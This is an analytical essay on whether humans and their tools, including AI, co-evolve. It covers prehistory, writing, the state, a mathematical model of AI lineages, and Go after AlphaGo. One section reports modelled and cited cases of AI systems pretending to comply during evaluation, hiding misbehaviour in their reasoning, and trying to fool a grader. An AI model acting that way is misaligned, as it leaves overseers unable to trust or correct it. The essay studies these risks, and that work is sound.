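The first premise of the co-evolution argument is that tools have always shaped the people who depend on them. Archaeologists can check much of this against stones, bones and ash. The evidence supports the general claim well, but some famous accounts of how tools shaped humans go beyond it.

### Stone tools, hands and teeth

Stone tools may be older than the human genus. In July 2011 a team in Kenya found tools from about 3.3 million years ago, half a million years before the earliest known fossils of *Homo*, according to Scientific American's *Archaeologists Take Wrong Turn, Find World's Oldest Stone Tools*. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues write in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* that scholars had long supposed *Homo* made the first tools. The claim that these tools predate *Homo* has critics, and Braun,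 Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025) cite one of them in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*.

The evidence is firmer for the sharp-edged flakes known as Oldowan tools, which appear at a few sites in Ethiopia and Kenya between 2.9 and 2.6 million years ago. At Namorotukunan, another site in Kenya, Braun's team found tools in three layers dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The makers chose particular kinds of rock and used much the same technique for about 300,000 years, while the region grew drier and its climate less stable. That is about 12,000 generations of 25 years each, which is plenty of time for tool use to affect how the users' bodies evolved.

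The hand is the obvious place to look for such an effect. Humans have a long, strong thumb and a separate muscle that bends its tip with force, and *Hafted technologies likely reduced stone tool-related selective pressures* treats the making and use of flaked tools as one of the clearest explanations for these traits. *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity* reports models of a thumb muscle together with the bones of several extinct species. In these models, efficient opposition, the movement that brings the thumb against the fingers, appeared about 2 million years ago, possibly with *Homo*. *Australopithecus*, the earliest proposed toolmaker, did not have it. If these dates are right, tools came before the well-adapted thumb, as one would expect if tool users with better thumbs had more surviving children.

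That order of events fits the explanation but does not prove it. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* reports that primates with larger brains tend to have longer thumbs whether or not they make tools, so a long thumb alone is not evidence of toolmaking.

The case that stone tools affected teeth and jaws is better supported. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* finds this to be the only prominent example of stone tools affecting the head, apart from traits connected with brain size and language. Zink and Lieberman showed that cutting and pounding food with stone tools before eating it greatly reduces the work of chewing, so early *Homo* could manage with smaller teeth. Tools made this change possible but not inevitable, since *Paranthropus*, a relative of early *Homo*, seems to have made tools too, yet kept its massive teeth.

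Once their teeth had shrunk, early humans may have become irreversibly dependent on tools to prepare their food. If so, this is a very old example of such dependence. An individual could stop using tools, but a group that gave them up altogether would have gone hungry. Yet the tool's user still decided what to cut and why, much as people who depend on the power grid still decide how to run it.

Genes have also changed in response to human habits much more recently. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as they grow up. Some human populations with a long history of raising cattle have kept it, and the usual explanation is that dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could drink milk as adults. *Not by Selection Alone* calls this the best-known example of genes and culture evolving together, with some of the strongest selection yet estimated in the human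 genome, although researchers are still studying its timing and mechanism.

### Fire and the cooking hypothesis

People used fire long before they could make it. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) examines the bones of small mammals from a cave in South Africa. Only burnt bone glows under blue light when viewed through a red filter. Both this method and infrared spectroscopy indicated that all 32 white and grey bones from the older of two layers were burnt. The layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, and the team thinks the older end of that range is more likely. Wildfires rarely cause burning deep inside a cave, so early humans probably carried the fire in from outside and kept it going until it went out. Most of the bones came from owl pellets that covered the cave floor, so they are evidence of a fire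 there but not of cooking.

The earliest known evidence of fire-making is much younger. At Barnham in Suffolk, archaeologists found baked sediment about 415,000 years old, flint handaxes cracked by heat, and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so people probably brought it there on purpose, as Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) explains. The previous oldest evidence, from sites in France, was 50,000 years old. The team spent four years ruling out a wildfire, according to the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier*.

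These finds matter for the primatologist Richard Wrangham's well-known hypothesis that cooking explains why *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago, had a smaller gut and a larger brain than its ancestors. Cooked food takes less energy to digest, which could have left more for the brain. If he is right, a technology helped to produce the human mind, and cooking is one of the best examples for the co-evolution argument.

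The main objection is that brains began to grow long before the earliest archaeological evidence of fire, which *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* dates to about a million years ago. The older layer at Wonderwerk may close much of that gap, but occasionally taking fire from natural blazes is very different from regular cooking, which Marin-Monfort's team also places much later. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* considers cooking by the earliest *Homo erectus* unlikely, and suggests that pounding, cutting and fermenting food could account for the same changes in the body.

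Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, raise a different objection, based on energy. They estimate that gathering plants yields about 1,400 kilocalories an hour, and that cooking adds a few hundred to this at most, less than the energy needed to tend a fire. Hunting large animals yields about 16,000 an hour. One hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if they could keep the meat from rotting and lions from stealing it. Ben-Dor and Barkai therefore conclude that people first kept fires to smoke meat and scare off predators. Their case is stronger for plants than for meat. By their own estimate, cooking adds about 1,200 kilocalories an hour to the return from meat, more than the "high hundreds" they allow for tending the fire. The figure for large game also comes from only eight records of recent hunters with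 bows and spears.

Two archaeologists built broader theories on this kind of material. In *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65), André Leroi-Gourhan argued that walking upright freed the hands for tools and the face for speech, and that people then gradually moved functions out of the body, with flint taking over cutting from the teeth and writing eventually taking over from memory. In *The Artificial Ape* (2010), Timothy Taylor argued that technology came before large brains and made them possible. His main example is the baby sling, which he thought let mothers carry helpless infants and so raise children whose heads grew mostly after birth. The early dates for stone tools fit Taylor's order of events, but slings rot, and nobody has found one nearly old enough to test the idea.

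The record supports the co-evolution argument's first premise even if Wrangham and Taylor are both wrong. The second premise, that dependence on tools did not on the whole reduce people's control, is harder to test with bones. Fire-making is probably the best prehistoric evidence for it. People who could light a fire no longer had to wait for lightning or keep an ember alive, so they could camp where they liked and live in colder places. This gave them more control, in the sense that they could reliably get what they wanted. But we can't learn from the ash who in the group decided when to light a fire.

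The historical record is also no guarantee that people will like the next change. An evolutionary biologist warns in Daily Maverick's *Smaller brains?* (2025) that evolution in a world with AI could alter or even eliminate some of the most cherished human traits.

### Writing and the mind outside the head

Writing is a closer parallel to AI than a handaxe is, because it took over mental work. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks instead of exercising their memories, and that they will seem wise without being so.

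Thamus was partly right, though defenders of new technology like this story because his alarm now looks absurd. The Conversation's *AI is killing choice and chance* points out that writing and then printing ended centuries-old traditions of oral storytelling. Few people today could recite an epic, though most would say that what they gained was worth losing the skill. Some of the gains went to others, such as rulers, who could use written registers to tax subjects who couldn't read them.

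Socrates goes on to complain that a written text only repeats itself when questioned. He considered this a fault, but it also protects the reader. A book can mislead, but it can't learn which flattery works on its reader and adjust the next page. An AI assistant can, and the mathematical model of the advisor that cultivates reliance depends on this ability. People's long experience with books is therefore only weak evidence that they will keep their independence from AI assistants.

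In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that people are cyborgs by nature, with or without implants, because human brains are unusually good at making outside tools part of their thinking. His earlier paper with David Chalmers gives the standard example. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the street, much as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, partly because he always carries it and trusts it without checking.

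If they are right, a person who relies on a device need not be giving control to something foreign, since the device may be part of the person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself. It is less helpful about control, which depends more on who can write in Otto's notebook than on whether the notebook is part of his mind. Otto wrote the entries himself. Suppose instead that a company could revise them overnight, and that a museum could pay to have its own address appear whenever he looked for a different one. Otto would still find the notebook reliable and trust it without checking, and his trust would now let others mislead him.

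### Engineers as agents of mutation

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee writes that for most of his 40-year career he believed the software he wrote was purely the product of his own decisions, a belief he calls a "creationist" illusion. He now thinks that programming languages, code libraries, search engines and other people's programs shaped the software more than his intentions did. Once a product is released, the culture around it affects its success and development at least as much as its design does.

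He borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Every boat is a copy of another boat. A bad one sinks and nobody copies it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. The builders supply the variations. Lee thinks engineers play the same part in software, as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process, and he suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. His 2017 essay on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd* compares programmers to breeders of cows or wheat, who steer an evolution that they didn't design. (Samuel Butler had compared machines to evolving species in the nineteenth century, and later researchers have written equations for this kind of mutual dependence.)

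Lee argues that laws constraining only the makers of technology are based on the assumption that the makers determine the outcome. He thinks this is why privacy laws have mostly produced small print and pop-ups, and that educating users might work just as well. In his view, governments can influence the process with incentives and penalties, but they cannot direct it. He therefore answers no to the question in his title, because "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

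The second half of that sentence is true, but the first half is about a very demanding kind of control. Lee points out that 7.8 billion people have never collectively controlled anything, and that no engineer foresees what a technology will become. Both points are fair, and the first is a useful warning against claiming that "humanity" is losing control without saying which people had it. But neither is about the control that particular people have over particular decisions.

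Alain's boats show the difference. No fisherman ever controlled how boats developed in Brittany, but he did decide when to sail, where to fish, and whether to fish for food or for the market, and he could turn back if the weather changed. If his boat picked its own fishing grounds, he would lose the first level of control, the individual decision, though he might not miss it. If the boat's owner in Paris also set the catch, the fisherman would lose the second. If he could no longer navigate home by himself, he would lose most of the third. All of this could happen while the evolution of boats remained as uncontrolled as before.

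Lee's own essay contains evidence that people have some control to lose. He says that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. A crew that can reliably turn a supertanker controls it, however slowly it turns. He calls the risk of an Orwellian state very real. He also doubts that keeping a human in the loop of an autonomous weapon would help if a machine is effectively controlling the human. That doubt makes sense only if people normally have some control over their decisions that a machine could take away.

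Comparing software to boats is also more reassuring than it should be. Bad boats sink with their crews aboard, so the surviving designs tend to be good for fishermen. Software survives by spreading, which it can do by being useful or by being hard to leave. In 2017 Lee expected that programs whose behaviour did not benefit humans would very likely die out, but the later essay blames bad outcomes on technologies that succeed because they propagate well. Lee takes people's acceptance of privacy notices as a sign that they will choose to give up their privacy, but he also describes their choice as accepting inscrutable terms or going away. People who accept may have no tolerable way to refuse.

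Lee expects rapid co-evolution to destroy many careers, and he quotes with approval the philosopher Daniel Dennett's fear that people will overestimate their thinking tools, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence". But he is optimistic about the long-term outcome. In his book he considers symbiosis more likely than either the annihilation of humans or their merger with machines, according to a review of *The Coevolution* in *Philosophy in Review*. Symbiosis only means that two parties live together and depend on each other, however, so either one could still dominate.

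### States and corporations as earlier machines

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman argues that people gave many of society's decisions to artificial agents centuries ago. Both sides of the debate, by contrast, assume that people have made these decisions themselves until now, using tools. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Handing Over Control with David Runciman* describes these agents, states and corporations, as robots that already rule the world. On this view, they can do far more than any individual and need never die. They have made people richer, safer and healthier than earlier generations could have imagined, but they may yet destroy them.

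The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who called the state an artificial man in 1651. Runciman takes this fairly literally. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Handover*, he argues that from the seventeenth century onward, modern states and corporations combined ordinary people into machine-like "artificial persons" that could process more information than any individual and pursue projects longer than a human life. A state can owe a debt after everyone who agreed to it has died, and a corporation can keep pursuing profit even if most of its staff would rather it did something else.

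The history of the state is less comforting than that of the handaxe. A citizen who receives a tax bill did not set the tax and may not know who did. Citizens eventually gained some power over the state's goals through parliaments and the vote, and some power to reverse its decisions through the courts. But they gained these powers after the state had become powerful, over a long period and often by force. Runciman's precedent therefore shows that people can win back some control over an artificial agent, but that this may take generations.

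Runciman regards states and corporations as "both like and unlike AIs", a phrase quoted in Kirkus Reviews' review of *The Handover*. The most important difference is that states and corporations have human parts, while AI has none. A ministry can't send out a tax bill or an eviction order unless officials do the work, and officials can delay, leak the plan or take pity. When states and corporations use AI, they can replace some of these people and become even more impersonal. This combination therefore worries Runciman more than AI acting alone. Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the New Yorker, quoted on the Apple Books page for *The Handover*, takes his point to be that an alliance between "even a democratic government and a safe-ish A.I." could derail civilisation.

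The state is a weak precedent for AI because giving a decision to the state means giving it to other people, which is why citizens had something to bargain with. If AI weakens their bargaining position, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts, the method by which people tamed the first artificial agents, such as the state, may not work once those agents are combined with AI. A reviewer in Merion West reads *The Handover* as a plea for liberal democratic states to discipline the people who now control the technology. This may be the only remedy available, but it relies on one kind of artificial agent, the state, to restrain others, the companies, whose products it also wants to use.

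### Tools that decide

One can accept that people and their tools have always co-evolved without being reassured by it. In an essay in The Conversation, researchers at the Applied Ethics Center of UMass Boston agree that the history of technology has always been a history of co-evolution, but argue that AI is changing people for the worse. Aristotle held that people acquire practical judgment by exercising it. Managers who decide whom to hire, which loan to approve or where to send the police get better at these decisions with practice. If programs make the decisions, the next generation of managers will not get that practice.

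The essay separates this from the familiar problem of biased algorithms, which it argues better data and modelling could reduce or even solve. Even a perfectly fair hiring program would deprive managers of practice. The essay adds that recommendation engines may confine people to their own pasts, because they predict what people will like from what they liked before. It also asks whether states will go on protecting human rights if people become predictable, since the idea of rights rests on a picture of humans as unpredictable and self-governing. This last step is weak, because nobody thinks people with very predictable habits have a weaker claim to a fair trial. The point about practice is much better, because it explains how an organisation could keep the formal right to overrule a program but lose the people who would know when to do it. The essay offers no measurements, so it doesn't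 show how large the effect is.

Critics of the co-evolution argument usually object that AI makes decisions itself, whereas earlier tools left decisions to people. Someone using a handaxe still chose which carcass to cut. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* argues that when a car drives itself and a program does the writing, people still choose their ends but no longer choose the means, and soon could not achieve those ends without the machine.

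The best reply is that tools in the narrow sense were never the only things people relied on. They have also relied on animals, experts and institutions, all of which decide. The essay IAI's *The end of being human* takes this further than most. It holds that all living things have cognitive capacities, even plants and clams, and that people and computers now form "cognitive assemblages", groups whose human and artificial members depend on each other. On this view a machine that decides is one more partner in an old kind of arrangement. Some ordinary examples show how the three levels of control work out:

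| Who or what decides | The decision | Who sets the goal | Who can take the decision back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A horse | Where to put its feet | The rider | The rider, by reining in or getting off |
| A doctor | Which drug to prescribe | The patient, mostly | The patient, by refusing or asking another doctor |
| A tax office | What each citizen owes | The legislature | A court, on appeal |
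| A loan-scoring program | Who gets credit | The bank | The bank, if its staff can still assess a loan |

The reply works against the simple version of the objection, that a machine is a threat merely because it makes decisions. People have delegated decisions for thousands of years without losing control of their lives. A ship's passenger, for example, chooses the destination and leaves the navigation to the crew.

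Such partnerships may not always be safe for the weaker partner. The IAI essay cites the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory that mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, descend from free-living organisms that other cells absorbed and only partly digested. The merger greatly benefited the cell and made complex life possible, but the organisms that became mitochondria no longer live on their own.

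The older arrangements also had a safeguard that was easy to overlook because it was a by-product of ordinary work. A patient can get a second opinion only because medical schools keep training doctors, and doctors maintain their ability to judge other doctors by practising. A program that diagnoses patients doesn't train the people who might overrule it. If hospitals rely on it and young doctors stop learning to diagnose, patients will still have the right to refuse treatment, but there may be nobody left who can advise them on whether to do so.

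## Mathematical and evolutionary models of mutual dependence

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in "Darwin among the Machines" that people and machines would need each other. He wrote that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since they would depend on humans as humans depend on the lower animals. The comparison is not very comforting, because people who depend on chickens make sure there are plenty of them but don't necessarily treat them kindly.

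*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model, in which helpfulness works much as insurance does for an investor. Lo and Zhao find that dependence can favour AI systems that benefit people, but only while the systems can't easily recover from failures on their own and people take care to help the right ones.

### Helping people as insurance

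The unit of AI in the model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as those of one AI model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a *self-directed* instance uses everything it earns to finance more copies. An *aligned* instance spends part of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health, so it finances fewer copies. Both terms describe only behaviour, and the model applies whether or not any AI wants anything.

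Suppose aligned AI instances make people richer, and people then run more AI. The extra demand can't by itself sustain aligned behaviour, because it benefits every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. A helpful lineage can survive competition only if it has some advantage that its rivals lack.

Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can favor helpful models. Copies of a model run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, and often on the same infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Someone then has to restore them. If people prefer to restore the instances that have helped them, helpfulness slightly disadvantages the lineage in normal times but benefits it after a disaster.

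Such insurance can be worthwhile even if it lowers average growth, because growth multiplies. A population that doubles nine times and then shrinks to a hundredth ends up about five times its original size, although its average growth factor of 1.8 would suggest more than 350 times. Over many generations, the winner is therefore the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth. If people help only after failures, a lineage in which a share f of the instances is aligned has this growth rate:

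I(f) = p × log[(1 − s)H + A + frH] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| I(f) | Expected logarithm of the lineage's growth per generation |
| f | Share of the lineage's instances that are aligned, from 0 to 1 |
| p | Probability that a shared failure strikes in a given generation |
| c | Share of its earnings that an aligned instance gives up |
| s | Accuracy: the chance that people help an aligned instance; they help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s |
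| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances |
| H | Copies that human help restores per instance helped |
| A | Copies per instance that the lineage restores by itself |
| m | Copies that a self-directed instance finances in a normal generation |

The first term covers generations with a failure and the second covers normal ones. A larger f raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best share often lies between the extremes.

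### The two thresholds

Selection favours some aligned behaviour only if people are accurate enough in choosing which systems to help. The accuracy s must exceed

[(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Lo and Zhao use an example in which failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping people takes 10 percent of earnings. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, the formula gives 0.118/0.138, or about 86 percent.

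To see why, we can follow two lineages of equal size for 100 generations. Failures occur in two of those generations. One lineage is entirely self-directed; in the other, 15 percent of instances are aligned. People restore one copy for each instance they help.

| | 95% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the partly aligned lineage relative to its rival after 98 normal generations | 0.23 | 0.23 |
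| Share of the self-directed lineage left after each failure | 5% | 20% |
| Share of the partly aligned lineage left after each failure | 18.5% | 29% |
| Relative size after both failures | 3.1 | 0.48 |

In both cases, the partly aligned lineage loses a lot of ground in normal times. At 95 percent accuracy, its gains during the two failures more than make up for this, and selection favours a share of about 15 percent. At 80 percent, people mistakenly rescue so many self-directed instances that the insurance doesn't make up for the lost ground, and the favoured share is zero.

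The other threshold limits how well a lineage can restore itself. Aligned behaviour survives only if A/H is below

rp / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

If people are 95 percent accurate, this limit is about 0.13. A lineage that can do a tenth as much restoring as people can is under the limit, but the favoured share has already fallen to 4 percent. If the lineage can do a fifth as much, the share is zero. Even if people never made a mistake, the limit would be only 0.20, so aligned behaviour can disappear long before AI matches people's ability to repair it.

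These thresholds look hard to meet partly because people in this version of the model never reward helpful systems in normal times. The full model allows such rewards. At 95 percent accuracy, a bonus worth about 11 percent of normal earnings covers the cost of helping, and selection then favours full alignment however rare failures are. Since customers already pay for AI services every month, the reward could matter more than the insurance. But it protects the public only if customers pay for what benefits people, and they can also end up paying for a system that flatters them.

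### How the protection wears away

AI depends less on people as it gets better at repairing itself. In the example, each unit of earnings spent on people brings nine units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on self-repair brings more than nine, the best policy switches abruptly to spending nothing on people. Growth alone can have the same effect. If a fixed amount of human help is spread over more and more instances, each gets less of it, and a lineage with even a little ability to restore itself eventually has no reason to earn that help.

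People may also stop checking which systems have been helpful, because checking takes time and money. Lo and Zhao divide humanity into people who check and people who help failed systems indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, checking is a public good that only the checkers spend time and money on, so they grow more slowly than the others and their share shrinks towards zero. Accuracy then falls below the threshold and aligned AI disappears. If checkers get some private benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it, because a few checkers can't make it advantageous for AI to be helpful.

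The model treats checking as a trait that people inherit, which is an odd assumption because people can also pay inspectors out of taxes. Societies often provide public goods this way, including food inspection. But free riding doesn't need generations of natural selection, because a company that skips an expensive evaluation saves money that same year and its competitors notice.

### How much help people would need

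Some aligned behaviour may persist, but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If a unit of self-directed activity does half as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, and AI's influence has no upper limit, at least a third of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive alongside an ever larger AI population. In the example with 95 percent accuracy, selection favours 15 percent, which is less than half of that minimum.

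The outcome then depends on whether AI can do without people. If it can outgrow them unaided, the human population falls towards zero. If it can't restore itself at all, the decline in people leaves fewer of them to repair it, so the next failures shrink the AI population and its harmful influence on people fades. Within the model, Butler was half right. Complete dependence keeps machines from eliminating people, but it does so by making the machines collapse, and people may suffer badly first.

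In intermediate cases, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the failures. In 52 percent of the runs, people reached the required level of alignment within ten human generations. In one successful run, five early failures held AI back long enough for the human population to grow and become more useful to it. In an unsuccessful run, there was only one early failure, and AI grew too fast.

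Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of the model's parameters. The favoured share was enough for human survival in only 2.4 percent of them, but this rose to 36 percent when people paid a 20 percent bonus in normal times. Lo and Zhao stress that these figures are not probabilities, because they chose the parameter ranges for illustration. The gap between the figures is more informative than either one alone, because it shows how strongly the pessimistic result depends on leaving out ordinary rewards.

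### When punishment rewards pretence

People can act before failures occur, because they currently decide which systems to deploy and fund. They could penalise self-directed systems by cutting their access to computing power. In the model, this works if people can tell which systems are self-directed. If they can't, a system may do better by appearing aligned during evaluation, or by spreading through channels that people don't control, than by complying honestly.

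In one numerical example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, successfully pretending to comply reduces it by 15 percent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that removes 90 percent of a system's growth almost wipes out openly self-directed systems. But it also falls on compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, so compliant systems as a group keep 82 percent of their possible growth, compared with 85 percent for the pretenders. Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent.

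Better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment. If the error rate in this example fell from 10 percent to 5 percent, there would be no upper limit on the penalty. This assumes pretending stays as hard as before, which might not be true of more capable systems. Lo and Zhao cite real cases that resemble the problem, including an experiment in which models penalised for visible misbehaviour in their reasoning learned to hide it, and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents trying to understand or fool the system that graded them.

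Penalising AI also requires people who can still manage without it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao calculate how much of this ability would be preserved by selection among people. The share of human activity that stays independent equals the probability of a serious AI failure in a human generation divided by the fraction of potential output people give up to stay independent. If they give up 30 percent and such failures occur in 3 percent of generations, a tenth of human activity stays independent. If AI becomes ten times as reliable, the share falls to a hundredth. In the model, people's power to penalise AI depends on this independence, so they have less control over machines that are more reliable. Lo and Zhao compare this result with gradual disempowerment.

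### Could people and AI become one individual?

Lo and Zhao treat people and AI as two separate populations that affect each other. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the journal PNAS whether the two could merge into one evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Such mergers have happened before, as when single cells became parts of animals and solitary insects became members of colonies.

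*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a passage in which Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI that spreads through institutions, advising people and adapting to them without ever reproducing. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which people provide reproduction and energy and AI serves as the informational hub. It mentions AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education as early signs. Writing and the state have also influenced people and made them dependent, and a new evolutionary individual would require much more than influence and dependence.

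Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out what that would be. Combinations of people and AI would have to differ from one another, reproduce as combinations, and pass their differences on to their descendants. He calls such a transition autogenic if the new part originates within the lineage that absorbs it, as AI would, having been made by people. He considers three routes:

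- AI systems persist without reproducing, but shape the conditions in which people succeed and have children. Rainey thinks that today's large language models broadly fit this description. On its own, this route does not produce a new individual.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then form lasting partnerships with people, like two species in a symbiosis.
- Children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already argued that this needs no change to human genes, only a rule that the algorithms on the parents' devices pass to the child's.

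Companies may be the most plausible case. They compete and differ, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The market would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves most successfully. Rainey expects that such companies would select and keep staff according to how well they followed the AI's routines. People would then lose control of individual decisions and probably of the goals as well, since the goals would come with the copied system.

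In every known merger of this kind, the parts have lost some autonomy, though not always equally. In the merger that produced mitochondria, the other partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But people, unlike mitochondria, have wishes, and a person who could no longer set goals would have lost control in the ordinary sense, even if the merged whole was stable and did well.

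Nothing else would necessarily have gained that control either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what more a combination of people and AI would need to be a cognitive individual. The question implies that the combination could evolve as a unit without thinking as one.

All this remains speculative. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that Rainey's paper only clarifies how a merger could be recognised and does not predict one.

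### Do AI systems evolve?

The model and the merger both depend on AI systems forming lineages that selection can act on. Lo and Zhao say AI models replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training and compete for resources. Rainey, however, sees today's systems as "persistence without descent", because companies update them and no system reproduces independently.

The disagreement is partly about words. A model that runs on more servers this year than last has in one sense multiplied, and an unpopular model can die out. But an animal breeder has to wait for a useful variation, while engineers can change a model's behaviour on purpose. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* contrasts a "breeder" scenario with an "ecosystem" one, in which AI variants compete, recombine and spread with little oversight. Today's industry is closer to the breeder scenario, since companies choose which models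 to train and retire.

Selection in the model would also be slow. In simulations of what happens after human controls end, Lo and Zhao found that lineages typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to the favoured behaviour. That is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, during which engineers would have redesigned the systems many times. So for now, the equations probably describe competition between companies better than evolution among machines. A company can drop an unprofitable safeguard in a week, and it restores its systems after a failure because they earn money, whether or not they benefited the public.

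The model also assumes that each instance in a lineage acts independently, so a lineage can be 15 percent aligned. Copies of one model may instead all behave alike. Lo and Zhao work out this case too, and with the numbers used above, the accuracy that people need rises from 86 percent to 99.4 percent.

The most basic data for testing these ideas would be a record of failures that hit a whole model family at once, showing how often they happen and how much of the recovery needed people. Lo and Zhao could find no such record for the kind of failure they have in mind, which eliminates every instance except those someone restores. Companies store copies of their models' weights, so such severe failures may be very rare, in which case the insurance would be worth little.

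Researchers could also follow successive versions of many models to see whether behaviour carries over from one version to the next, and whether versions that benefit people gain users after accounting for price and capability. If those versions do gain users, ordinary rewards already favour helpful systems. For Rainey's companies, researchers could check whether businesses that start from a copy of another firm's AI system resemble that firm more than they resemble their other competitors, and whether the resemblance lasts after the staff have changed.

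## What happened to human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go since 2016 comes close to a natural experiment, in which conditions change for a whole group of people without a researcher arranging it. Within a few years of the match in Seoul, professionals everywhere could study with programs stronger than any human, and archives record how they played before and after. Some of the evidence supports the co-evolution argument, that people learned from the machines and improved, and some supports the handover argument, that people learned to copy them.

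### Did professionals get better?

The largest test is *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, which Minkyu Shin and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2023. They used a superhuman Go program to score about 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move the program would have chosen. If the player's move gives a 48 percent chance and the program's gives 52, the player has lost four percentage points. The smaller this loss, the better the decision. The scoring took 58 billion simulated positions, or about 10,000 per move.

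The team also measured each game's novelty by finding the first move at which it departed from every earlier game in the archive. The sooner this move came, the more novel the game.

The quality of players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017, according to Scientific American. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a novel move was on average worse than a familiar one, but afterwards novelty was associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have pushed players to abandon tradition and explore.

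Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar result in 749,190 moves. Professionals made fewer and smaller errors once a strong program was publicly available, and they improved most in the early part of the game.

The early part of the game is also where memory helps most. Go players have always learned standard sequences for the corners, called *joseki* in Japanese, and the programs have produced new ones that can run to dozens of moves. A professional who plays one from memory will get an almost perfect score, even if they don't know why the moves are good. Memorising could also explain part of the rise in novelty. The first time a professional copies a program's move, it is new to the archive, so it can count as human novelty even though no human thought of it.

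Another difficulty is that an AI scores the moves. If players imitate programs, a program will rate their moves more highly, whatever else has changed. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study by Shin's team, defends the method on the ground that only a superhuman program can recognise an improvement in expert play, because a program of human strength could not detect that a player had overtaken it. This is a good defence in Go, where the programs' wins show that their judgement is better. But the score assumes strong play from both sides afterwards, so it penalises a slightly inferior move that may be the best choice against a human who is likely to answer it badly.

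There is no control group either. The programs reached almost everyone at about the same time, so some of the improvement could come from a talented new generation. The timing suggests otherwise, because the earlier study found that professionals improved only once they could see how AI evaluated the alternatives, not when they could see only the moves it played. A general rise in talent would be unlikely to coincide with that change. The finding is also some evidence against pure copying, since a list of moves would have been enough to copy from, although seeing the evaluations also makes good sequences easier to memorise.

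People who accept these data still disagree about how to interpret them. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues that the figures in the 2023 study show a minimal effect on human play. Both interpretations are possible because, with millions of moves, even a very small average change can be statistically clear.

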